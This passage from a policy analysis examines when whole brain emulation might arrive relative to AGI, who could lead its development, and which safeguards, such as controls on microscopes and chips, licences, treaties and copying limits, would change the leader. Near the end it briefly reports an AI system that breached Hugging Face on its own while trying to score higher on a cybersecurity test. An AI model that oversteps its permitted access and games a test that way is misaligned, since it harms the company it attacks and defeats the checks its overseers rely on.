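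Nearly three-quarters of the practitioners leaned towards thinking that an emulation would be the person revived. Other groups are less sure. McKenzie and colleagues cite a survey in which about half of cryonicists thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter. They also cite a newer survey of philosophers in which 40 percent called the body-copying machine death and 35 percent called it survival. Survival was slightly ahead when the same question was asked in the 2009 survey that Shulman used.

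Plenty of people might therefore volunteer, so a developer wouldn't need to force or trick anyone to get its first donor. But none of these groups represents the general public well, and the public's views would affect what the law allows and whether customers would buy an emulation's work.

### Forecasts for a mouse and a human

Maximilian Schons expects emulation much sooner than the neuroscientists do. In his essay for Asimov Press, he finds it plausible that his readers will live to see a human brain running on a computer. He expects an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, in three to eight years. If that works, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, at a cost of about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. He adds that the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human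 20 to 50 years longer.

Schons's main date for a human emulation is about 25 years earlier than the date by which the median neuroscientist was even 10 percent confident of one. Part of the gap may come from different definitions. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 memo that supplies many of the cost estimates for a human emulation, quotes Schons's dates and broadly agrees with them, but treats them as dates for a generic human brain whose connections never change. Such a model couldn't form new memories, so the neuroscientists' definition would exclude it.

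Schons's dates also depend on much better data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) names the lack of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. It projects that the cost of mapping a neuron will fall to about $1 by 2030. At that price, mapping a mouse's neurons would cost $70 million, and mapping a person's would cost $86 billion.

The official schedule for the mouse is slower. An American government programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033, according to Schons in Asimov Press. A mouse emulation before the late 2030s would probably require someone else to move faster than the programme. Schons also doesn't expect anyone to record the activity of every neuron in a mammal's brain soon, so his forecast depends on predicting that activity from the neurons' structure,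 which is unproven.

Earlier forecasts varied just as widely. The median arrival date across the scenarios in Sandberg's 2014 model was around 2060. In 2023 Robert McIntyre, the founder of Nectome, gave a talk about uploading a human within five years. According to the report on Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), he thought a human brain could be scanned in a year for less than $100 million. The memo's estimate for the microscopes alone is about 30 to 40 times as much. Less than 18 months of the five-year period remain, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain.

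### Emulation a year or more after AGI

Some people hoped emulation would come first because they thought it would make AI safer. Salamon reports an informal poll on this in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI*, taken at a workshop of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI. The "vast majority" of those polled thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Salamon gives no numbers, and people who attend such a workshop are not typical.

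Salamon offers three reasons to agree with them. We already know a lot about human psychology, so developers could choose suitable people to emulate and design institutions around them. Fast emulations could keep watch over later, less human AI. These emulations would also have more time to think for each unit of computing power, so they might develop AI by using careful theory instead of ever larger computers. All three reasons apply only if emulations exist before AGI.

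Emulation now looks unlikely to come before AGI. AI systems in late 2026 finish long programming tasks and prove important mathematical theorems by themselves, while the best model of a worm still can't learn. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts AGI within 20 years, and probably within five to ten. Emulation would come first only if Schons's dates were about right and AGI took longer than that, or if governments stopped people from building AGI.

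Once AGI exists, emulation could follow fairly quickly. The memo assumes that superintelligent AI would trace neurons, design experiments and write software at almost no cost. The remaining work would be physical, and mostly has to happen in order:

| Step | Time | What sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the rules by which neurons change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes one to three months to mature |
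| Testing the method on a mouse | 2–4 months | Each mistake means preparing and scanning again |
| Scanning a person | 2–4 months | The chemical preparation alone takes several weeks |

The steps add up to between seven and 20 months. The memo estimates a total of about six months if almost everything goes right, since the steps can overlap a little, but gives over a year as more realistic. According to the memo, even a superintelligence would probably have to cut up the brain. Getting petabytes of detail out of living tissue would require an enormous flow of data, which no known method could carry without damaging the tissue.

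A year still seems optimistic. Finishing the human scan in four months instead of a year would take 48,000 microscopes, far more than manufacturers can now supply. AI might help factories build them while the neurons mature, but somebody would have to order them before knowing whether the method worked on a mouse. The estimate also starts from superintelligent AI, which may arrive some time after the first AGI.

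### Who would lead after AGI

None of these surveys, including the 2009 poll, asks who would build the first emulation or whether that developer would respect ethical norms, so they don't show whether experts believe the claim about unscrupulous developers. But the order in which AI and emulation are likely to arrive affects who might build the first emulation.

If AGI comes first, today's emulation laboratories would have almost no head start. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that if AGI is ten years away, all the field's work before then would shorten the development of emulation after AGI by about two months, or three months if AGI is 20 years away. AI would replace most of the earlier work, and a brain map made today might lack molecular information that developers later need.

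The leader would then probably be whoever controlled the strongest AI and was willing to spend around $10 billion on equipment, which could be an AI company or its government. We would have to judge from their laws and habits how constrained they were.

AI companies might also sell access to their best models, as they do now. Many developers would then have similar AI, and the race would depend more on microscopes, donors and permission. In that case, ethical norms could affect the result much more than they do today.

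Following those norms would also take up a larger share of a shorter project. The eleven-week wait for European approval of an animal experiment, a small part of a five-year project, would add 21 percent to a one-year project. The memo suggests that a cautious developer might test monkeys before scanning a person, which could add several more months. A developer that skipped both the approval wait and the monkey tests could finish first even if a careful rival had slightly better AI.

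This changes how we should judge the first of the four claims. At present, gaps in neuroscience hold back every developer, scrupulous or not. If AI supplied the missing knowledge, the remaining work would be experiments on animals and people, which ethical norms slow down. In a world with AGI, the developer least constrained by those norms would therefore have a better chance of arriving first, provided it had access to the AI.

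### What the lead would be worth

The first developer of emulation would gain much less power if AGI already existed. In their arguments, Shulman and Hanson assume that emulations would be the best workers available, or close to it. Early emulations would cost far more than human professionals, and the cost gap with AI would be even larger. By the memo's estimate, the 20,000 chips that run one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. A current model can write a 2,000-word document for a few cents, while an emulation would need several hours on those chips.

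Emulations would also be too slow to make up for this. The simulation updates each neuron every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At five times human speed, they have 20 microseconds for each step. The neuron calculations take about 11 of those, which leaves some time for passing signals between chips. At ten times human speed, each step would have to finish in 10 microseconds, which is too short for the neuron calculations alone.

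A developer might avoid these limits by training a smaller neural network to imitate the emulation, a process called distillation. By one estimate, matching the brain's mental work takes about a thousandth of the computing power that the detailed simulation uses. If distillation achieved the full saving, an hour would cost $40 instead of $40,000. For writing that document, the distilled network would be cheaper than a human professional but still much more expensive than AI.

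Distillation could also give an unscrupulous developer an advantage. To copy how someone's beliefs and memories change over years, a developer might have to run the full emulation through years of experience just to produce training data. If the emulation is conscious, that could be a very long and unpleasant job. An unscrupulous developer could run many such lives at once and might end up with a better product than a careful developer, which would need each emulation's continuing consent. But the market would be fairly small unless customers wanted emulations for reasons other than cheap labour.

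Some customers might still want emulation even if AI comes first, because an AI can't replace a particular person for someone who wants to go on living or a family that wants a relative back. A government might also trust copies of its own officials more than it trusts AI. The memo gives two reasons to doubt this: engineers can inspect and test AI more easily, and small errors in the emulation could leave the person "effectively drunk or insane".

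A lead in emulation would matter much more if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI and kept to the agreement. Emulations would then have fewer superior competitors, and developers could use existing AI to build them. The memo gives about a 1 percent chance that such a ban happens and that copies of trusted people would also be useful for safety, but this figure is very rough because it is the product of two 10 percent guesses. Under such a ban, the growth models would apply again, as would the worry that a ruthless developer might compound its lead.

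### Whether emulation research speeds up AI

Emulation research might bring AGI closer by helping people build brain-inspired AI. The Foresight Institute workshop report mentions this concern and says there was no consensus about it.

The argument that emulation research is harmful starts from the fact that developers will make partial models before a complete emulation, such as an accurate model of how one neuron changes over several days, or a small piece of cortex that can learn. An AI company, which doesn't need a faithful copy of a person, could take the piece of cortex, make it a thousand times larger and train it to do useful work. Developers with gaps in their data would also be tempted to fill them with machine learning, which can make a model more capable without making it more human. On this view, the research is dangerous for most of its course, and its main benefit, an AI-like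 mind with human values, comes only if someone finishes it.

Brain recordings could be useful to AI companies even without a working model of the brain. Language models learn by predicting text that people have written, and a network might learn something about how people think by predicting their brain activity. If developers spent decades collecting such expensive data, someone would probably try this before the first complete emulation.

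There is a good argument for treating brain maps differently, because they could do more for AI safety than for AI's abilities. The cortex seems to learn nearly everything by much the same method throughout. A map shows the result of that learning at one moment but reveals little about the method, which thousands of laboratory studies have already investigated. The parts of the brain that produce basic drives, perhaps including compassion, instead contain many small groups of neurons that work in different ways. A map would help researchers find the important groups, and understanding them might help people give AI better motives.

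This argument supports mapping brains more than emulating them. A useful emulation has to learn, so its developers would eventually need the rules by which neurons change, and AI companies would most like to know those rules. The argument is strongest for projects that only map the brain regions behind our drives.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* tries to put a number on the danger. It guesses that neuroscience contributes about 3 percent of progress in AI, and that a $100 million investment in emulation equals about 7 percent of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. That would bring AGI closer by

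$$0.03 \times 0.07 \times 365 \approx 0.8 \text{ days}$$

The low figure of 3 percent is based on the history of AI. The idea of neural networks came from the brain, but most of the important inventions since, including the transformer design behind today's language models, took little or nothing from neuroscience. With less favourable guesses, the acceleration rises to about four days.

The calculation suggests that small grants carry little risk, but it doesn't answer the argument about partial models. It assumes a dollar spent on emulation is no more dangerous than a dollar spent on other relevant neuroscience, although emulation projects deliberately look for the rules that would matter most to AI. Neuroscience may also have contributed little so far because it had produced few findings that AI could use. A full emulation project would cost far more than $100 million. If the effect grew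 in proportion to spending, $10 billion would bring AGI about eleven weeks closer.

Eleven weeks is small compared with the uncertainty about when AGI will arrive, especially when AI is improving so quickly without help from brain research. The spillover may have a larger effect on who, if anyone, finishes an emulation. A developer interested mainly in profit could stop once it had artificial cortex that did useful work, since it would gain little by spending billions more to reproduce a particular person's memories.

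## Safeguards that could change who leads and how fast

Most proposed safeguards for emulation are meant to prevent suffering or war rather than to choose which developer leads. Many would still affect the lead, and some could put the least scrupulous developer ahead.

### Who has to obey

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful developer would finish a human emulation six months before a careless one, and that following a new ethical rule would add nine months to a project. If only the careful developer follows the rule, the careless one finishes three months ahead, and the first human emulation arrives six months later than it would have without the rule.

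Now suppose that both developers need microscopes, and the manufacturers sell them only to customers who follow the rule. The careless developer could build its own, but that would take two years. It does better to spend nine months obeying, so the careful developer stays six months ahead. More generally, if the careful developer has a head start of $L$, the rule costs $D$, and replacing the controlled input takes $S$, the careful developer stays in front as long as

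$$D < L + S$$

A voluntary rule has $S = 0$, so the careful developer keeps its lead only if the rule delays it by less than that lead. Control over a scarce input allows much stricter rules, but only while the input stays scarce.

### Slowing down alone

The AI company Anthropic recently chose on its own to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the company's security and the model's alignment (how well its aims match what people want). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that chief executive Dario Amodei revealed the delay in a follow-up to his September essay calling for slower AI development. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more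 than a few months apart.

Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by two to three days. By that estimate, each day of Anthropic's delay postponed them by only one to two hours, probably because its rivals could keep going. An emulation developer could face a similar tradeoff. If it stopped growing for six weeks while a rival doubled every 12 weeks, the rival would grow by a factor of about 1.4 relative to it.

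Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, as James Miller did for emulation developers in 2008. Even people who want everyone to slow down have reason to fear slowing down first.

Outsiders also find it hard to check a voluntary pause. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when training starts. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2026), wants predictable, verifiable pacing across all the leading companies instead of "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Anthropic has accepted much of this, saying that a lasting global pause would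 need the leading laboratories to take part and a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

Voluntary restraint may work better through recruitment. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei's advice that new employees tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. He says these companies usually take more interest in a practice after a few such conversations. The commentary supports this approach but cautions that candidates may praise a practice mainly to get hired.

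Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on emulation worldwide, so recruitment could matter more than in larger fields. A developer with a reputation for cruelty might struggle to hire experts. This pressure on developers would fade once AI could do the experts' work.

### Money, microscopes and chips

Spending on emulation is so low that a handful of funders could attach conditions to much of it. They could, for example, require laboratories to treat an emulated mouse as carefully as a real one. But these conditions wouldn't bind a government or technology company that paid for its own project, and few others could afford a human emulation. Funders might set practices that later developers copy, but they probably couldn't determine who leads.

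Microscopes are a better point of control. Scanning a human brain in a year would take about 16,000 of them, and at today's output the world's manufacturers would need decades to make that many. A developer that secretly obtained 1,000 would need 16 years to scan one brain.

However, the microscopes are fairly simple, consisting of a laser, a camera, some optics and a moving stage. A state could assemble its own, so the controls would have to cover the parts as well. The controls would also stop working once somebody published or stole a good scan, because a developer with a copy wouldn't need a microscope.

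Owners of large computing centres could refuse to host developers who mistreat their emulations. They would at least know that someone was renting about 20,000 chips. But as computing power grows, far more people will own enough chips to run an emulation without needing anyone's permission.

The host would also have to know what the chips were doing. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that society needs to be able to govern any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. They suggest sending in a digital inspector that sees everything, reports whether anyone is committing a crime, and then discards its memory of the visit. Anyone could read the inspector's source code to check how it works.

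They also warn that encryption may make some things easier to hide. Strong encryption could stop thieves from copying an emulation, but it could also stop a host from discovering that the owner was torturing the emulation.

### Licences and monopolies

A government can also control developers directly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced AI models, which returned on 1 July. An October article in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the government's wider arrangements a de facto licensing system.

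A government can act quickly against a company in its jurisdiction, even without a licensing law. But a company that withdraws a product can often keep experimenting on it in private. An emulation developer ordered to stop sales might still keep its emulations, so a licence meant to protect the emulations would have to cover research as well as sales.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to regulate AI domestically first instead of waiting for an international agreement. A government could regulate emulation this way too and avoid years of negotiation. But developers abroad would gain ground, and some research might move abroad, as some monkey research moved from Germany to China.

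The case for a monopoly is strongest if emulation comes before AGI. Developers could then make emulations smarter by trial and error, at the risk of changing their values too. They could reduce this risk by waiting long enough between changes for the improved minds to work out how to make the next one safely. They could also stop after a modest improvement and have the emulations work on safe AI.

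Both plans fail if anyone else who can alter emulations doesn't follow them. A single owner, or a very strict regulator, could make everyone comply. A monopoly could also choose cautious people as its first volunteers instead of taking whoever was most willing to be scanned. People who worry more about a malicious owner than about accidents will find a monopoly less attractive.

A monopoly settles who leads, and its holder has less reason to hurry because it has no rivals. Much then depends on who holds the monopoly. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) describes a workshop where the AI researcher Ben Goertzel asked whether a few wise overseers would control AI better than the public. Goertzel favoured democratic control because, he argued, the people now in charge are corporate and military leaders who weren't chosen for their wisdom. Wiley doubts that voters know enough and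 fears that majorities would mistreat minorities.

Early emulations would be a tiny minority, probably without votes, so democratic control alone wouldn't protect them. A monopoly would leave them even more dependent on their owner, because a mistreated emulation couldn't turn to another developer for computing power.

### A treaty with joint inspectors

Rival powers could agree to limit experiments on emulations, but each would need to check that the others were complying. Shulman thinks emulations could do the checking. Each country would contribute emulations of people it trusts to joint inspection teams. All the members would see the same evidence, and each could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, to prevent them from communicating in secret code. They would also regularly be reset to an earlier saved state so that they couldn't take military secrets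 home.

These inspectors would be emulations themselves, so they would come too late to affect who emulates a human first. Until then, human inspectors would have to look for large orders of microscopes and chips. The scheme also relies on resetting inspectors, which strict ethical norms might forbid because each reset erases an inspector's recent experience. Shulman's inspectors would accept this willingly, but the earlier doubts about engineered consent apply to them too.

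A successful inspection system could also be dangerous. Shulman notes that a government could assign a loyal copy to watch each of the other residents. It could use these copies to enforce a liberal constitution or to create a permanent totalitarian state.

Bostrom and Shulman also discuss "treaty bots", AI systems that enforce agreements. Two rivals could build one together, but this fails if one side hides a weakness that the other can't detect. The less skilled side could instead design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it, but this works only if the less skilled side can build one that is good enough. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to help more with enforcing agreements than with reaching them.

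Talks between the United States and China suggest that an agreement would take a long time. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. President Trump met President Xi again in Shenzhen in November and said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Both governments are at least willing to discuss the problem, but letting foreign inspectors into a national laboratory would be a much bigger concession.

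A joint project would go further than a treaty, because its members would share the results and have less reason to race. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a related AI Futures Project plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. A similar emulation project would have no single national leader, but its members would have to negotiate its ethical norms and might settle on weaker ones than the strictest member wanted.

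### A ban until 2050

*Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021) calls for a global ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. We have no good theory of consciousness, and no theory of suffering that applies to different kinds of hardware, so nobody can calculate how much suffering such research might cause. Metzinger thinks it is unethical to take such a large risk without being able to estimate it. Governments could end the ban early or extend it as they learned more, and would have a duty to fund research on artificial suffering in the meantime.

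He also looks for ways to build machines that can't suffer. He thinks a system can suffer only if it is conscious, has a conscious model of itself, has experiences that are bad for it, and can't recognise those experiences as products of its own mind, so preventing any one of these would prevent suffering. This might help someone designing a new kind of AI, but it is much less useful to an emulation developer, who is trying to copy a brain that meets all four conditions.

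*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) replies that Metzinger's argument, as he states it, is unsound because it rests on a category error. Even people who accept the argument would have to decide what to ban. Mapping a dead person's brain doesn't create a conscious machine, so it might remain legal. Running an accurate mouse emulation would probably break the ban, while today's crude models of flies probably wouldn't.

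The ban would therefore affect animal emulations first. If Schons's forecasts are right, it would prevent or delay the first mouse emulation and expire soon after human emulation became possible. If the median neuroscientist's forecast is right, it would expire decades before anyone could emulate a person.

Computers would keep improving while the ban lasted. If the ban delayed the first human emulation by five years, and AI computing power doubled every ten months, developers would then have 64 times as much computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg prefer emulation to come sooner for this reason. A ban could prevent a great deal of suffering while it lasted and still make the eventual takeoff more abrupt.

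A ban that some countries ignored would also give those countries the lead. Metzinger expects strong commercial pressure against any restriction, because artificial suffering would become profitable as soon as it helped AI systems learn faster. He admits that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might produce the first case of it.

### Allowing only emulations whose suffering we can detect

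Regulators could allow emulation but require developers to know roughly how each emulation feels. One way to find out starts with a thought experiment based on the philosopher David Chalmers's work. In it, surgeons replace your neurons with chips that do the same jobs, at most a tenth of your brain at a time, while you keep looking at a red apple.

If your experience of red had turned into an experience of green by the end, much of the change should have happened between two neighbouring stages. The surgeons could switch back and forth between them. The apple would look red, then green, then red again, but because your brain still worked in the same way, you would insist that nothing had changed. It seems implausible that a rational person could miss something so obvious. So the finished digital brain, if it is conscious at all, probably has experiences similar to yours.

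A regulator could therefore approve only digital minds that surgeons could in principle produce from a healthy human brain by such steps. The developer would watch for the patterns that accompany suffering in people and prevent them, for example by keeping distressing events out of the emulation's surroundings. The developer could not delete the parts of the brain that produce pain, because the altered brain would no longer work like a healthy person's and we would lose our reason for thinking we knew how it felt.

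Human emulations could pass this test, but most other kinds of AI could not. Most brain-alteration experiments would also fail it, and those are the experiments where ignoring ethical norms gives the clearest speed advantage. Regulators could relax the rule slightly by allowing emulations of people with unusual abilities, or of people on certain drugs, if we understood their experiences well enough.

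The rule would be hardest to apply to the first human emulations. Developers will probably have to run faulty versions before they get a good one, and a faulty version would fail the test because it doesn't work like a healthy brain. Regulators would have to either block human emulation altogether or exempt early attempts, when suffering may be most likely.

A developer that adopted the rule alone would treat its own emulations better but give its rivals an advantage. Metzinger also cites the writer Magnus Vinding's warning that knowing how to detect suffering could help malicious people cause it more effectively.

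### Legal protection and limits on copying

Bostrom and Shulman argue that if a digital mind can give informed consent, nobody should make it work without that consent. They don't think consent is enough, because a developer could engineer it, or find one unusually compliant person who agreed to everything and let that person make a million copies of themselves. A law that required only consent would give an advantage to the developer with the most obedient donor.

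Limits on copying would deal with this more directly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) explains how cheap copying could lead to enormous numbers of short lives. Owners could immediately replace a deleted mind with a copy of the newest edition, so they would have a financial reason to delete older minds very often. Shulman and Bostrom add that unlimited copying would overwhelm a basic income and let anyone who could mass-produce loyal voters win elections. They suggest that a state might remove the incentive to mass-produce copies illegally by giving those copies less political power, even if they have the same moral status as everyone else.

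Another rule could require owners to store copies instead of deleting them. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving the states of early digital minds so that society can compensate them once it is safer to do so. By the earlier cost estimates, disks for one emulation's saved state would cost between $10,000 and $150,000, as much as running it for 15 minutes to four hours.

Storing a copy that has lived for a year is a trivial expense, but the disks for a copy made to do a one-hour job might cost more than the job. An hour-old copy should differ only slightly from its starting state, though, so the owner could store just the differences. A storage rule would therefore slow a developer much less than a rule requiring it to keep every copy running.

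Bostrom and Shulman also propose a safeguard for altered minds, in which an earlier saved state of the mind watches the effects of a change and can then approve or veto it. This would let some alteration experiments continue, though they would take more time and computing power. The safeguard wouldn't help a copy that had already suffered from a failed experiment.

Courts might struggle to enforce any of these rules against a superorganism. Its members accept deletion, so threatening to punish one of them would achieve little. Bostrom and Shulman suggest penalising the group's goals or the people who created it. They also warn that a group spread over several countries could survive action by any one country.

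Safeguards in one country would slow its own developers' takeoff and could help more permissive countries overtake it. Buyers in a large market could reduce this risk by refusing work from uninspected emulations. Foreign developers would then have to change their methods or lose those customers. But an engineering design looks the same whoever produced it, so buyers would need some way to prove where their suppliers' work came from.

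### Open science and computer security

Open science doesn't bind anyone, but it makes it harder for any developer to get far ahead. Whether this is good depends partly on who was ahead. Publishing everything would help careful developers catch up with a careless leader, but it would also reduce the margin ($L$ in the earlier formula) that lets a careful leader follow burdensome rules. Combining open science with purely voluntary norms could therefore leave careful developers worse off.

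A closed developer could also use what others publish without sharing its own work. Eon built its virtual fly from public work and didn't release the link between the brain and the body. That did little harm, but a developer that did the same with a human emulation could combine everyone else's published discoveries with its own unpublished ones.

Eckersley and Sandberg recommend open methods and free software, provided people can secure the computers that run emulations. They think the arrival of emulation could destabilise relations between countries if owners can't protect their computing time from theft, because a thief could then run stolen emulations on stolen computing power. If owners can protect it, a thief who copies an emulation still has to pay for chips to run it.

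Bostrom and Shulman explain why the temptation would be so strong. Killing a country's human population destroys its economy, but hackers who replaced a population of digital minds could leave the hardware undamaged and keep the output.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley said engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted at every stage, but nobody did because such systems are less convenient. Cloud companies often encrypted data to send it, then decrypted it to process it. That would be a serious weakness for an emulation, because its owner has to process its whole mind continuously.

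AI has since given attackers another tool. Axios reported in July 2026 that an AI system had breached the AI company Hugging Face by itself while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the incident had forced his company to pause its model training. AI may also help defenders, so one breach doesn't show which side will have the advantage, but it makes Eckersley and Sandberg's tentative optimism about security harder to rely on.

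Developers could share microscope designs, tracing software and results from flies while keeping every human scan secret. Sharing the functional model would be riskier, because anyone who stole a scan would then need only computing power to run it.

### Paying for scanning before neuron models

Funders could also try to influence which technologies mature first. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively prefer that scanning advance ahead of neuroscience, which is a reason to fund scans of many different people before anyone has a working functional model. Scans may also be less useful than neuron models for building brain-inspired AI, although researchers disagree about how dangerous it would be to aid that work.

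This policy conflicts with Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for an early, gradual arrival, because if the functional model came last, emulation could succeed suddenly and give the model's developer a large lead. The policy works best if many groups hold the scans and the functional model becomes public. If one company held both, scans from varied donors would give it a wider choice of workers, but no one else would share its power.

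Funders would need to spend most of the money on software because correcting the tracing costs far more than imaging, according to the Wellcome estimate that Asimov Press cites. Cheaper tracing would help every developer, regardless of its ethics.

### Which safeguards would change the leader

| Safeguard | Whom it binds | Effect on who leads | Effect on pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | The developer that pauses | Helps its rivals | Very small |
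| Funders' conditions | Mostly today's laboratories | Little | Slightly slower |
| Control of microscopes | Anyone who needs a new scan | Favours developers that comply | Slower if the rules are strict |
| Control of large computing centres | Anyone without enough chips | Favours developers that comply, at first | Slower if the rules are strict |
| National licensing | Developers within one country's reach | Shapes the national leader but may help foreign ones | Slower in that country |
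| World monopoly | Everyone else | Decides the leader | Probably slower |
| Treaty with inspection | Its members | Little between members, but may help outsiders | Slower |
| Ban until 2050 | Countries that enforce it | Little if global, otherwise helps countries that ignore it | Slower at first, perhaps more abrupt later |
| Detecting suffering | Developers that adopt it | Helps rivals that don't | Slower improvement |
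| Legal protection and copying limits | Developers in one country, and sellers to it if it checks | Helps permissive countries unless large markets shut them out | Slower takeoff |
| Open science | Nobody | Shortens every lead | Faster |
| Scanning first | Nobody | Favours whoever finds the functional model | Possibly later and more sudden |

Controls on microscopes and chips are the most promising way to keep a careful developer in the lead, because careless developers need that equipment too. A monopoly would secure the lead more firmly, but it could just as easily put a careless developer in charge permanently. Unilateral pauses and national laws can also change who leads, often by giving the lead to a less careful developer.

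A global ban or a well-inspected treaty would mainly change the pace, as long as every country capable of emulation took part. Funders' conditions would probably have little effect on who leads human emulation or how fast it develops. Methods for detecting suffering would affect neither unless developers had to use them, but they could give a regulator or supplier a standard to enforce.

The best approach may be to combine a fairly cheap ethical standard, such as storing copies of emulations instead of deleting them, with enforcement by suppliers that every developer needs. Microscope makers could enforce the standard first, and computing centres later. The microscope makers would have to start before anyone had a complete human scan, because they would lose most of their influence over any developer that obtained a copy of the scan.
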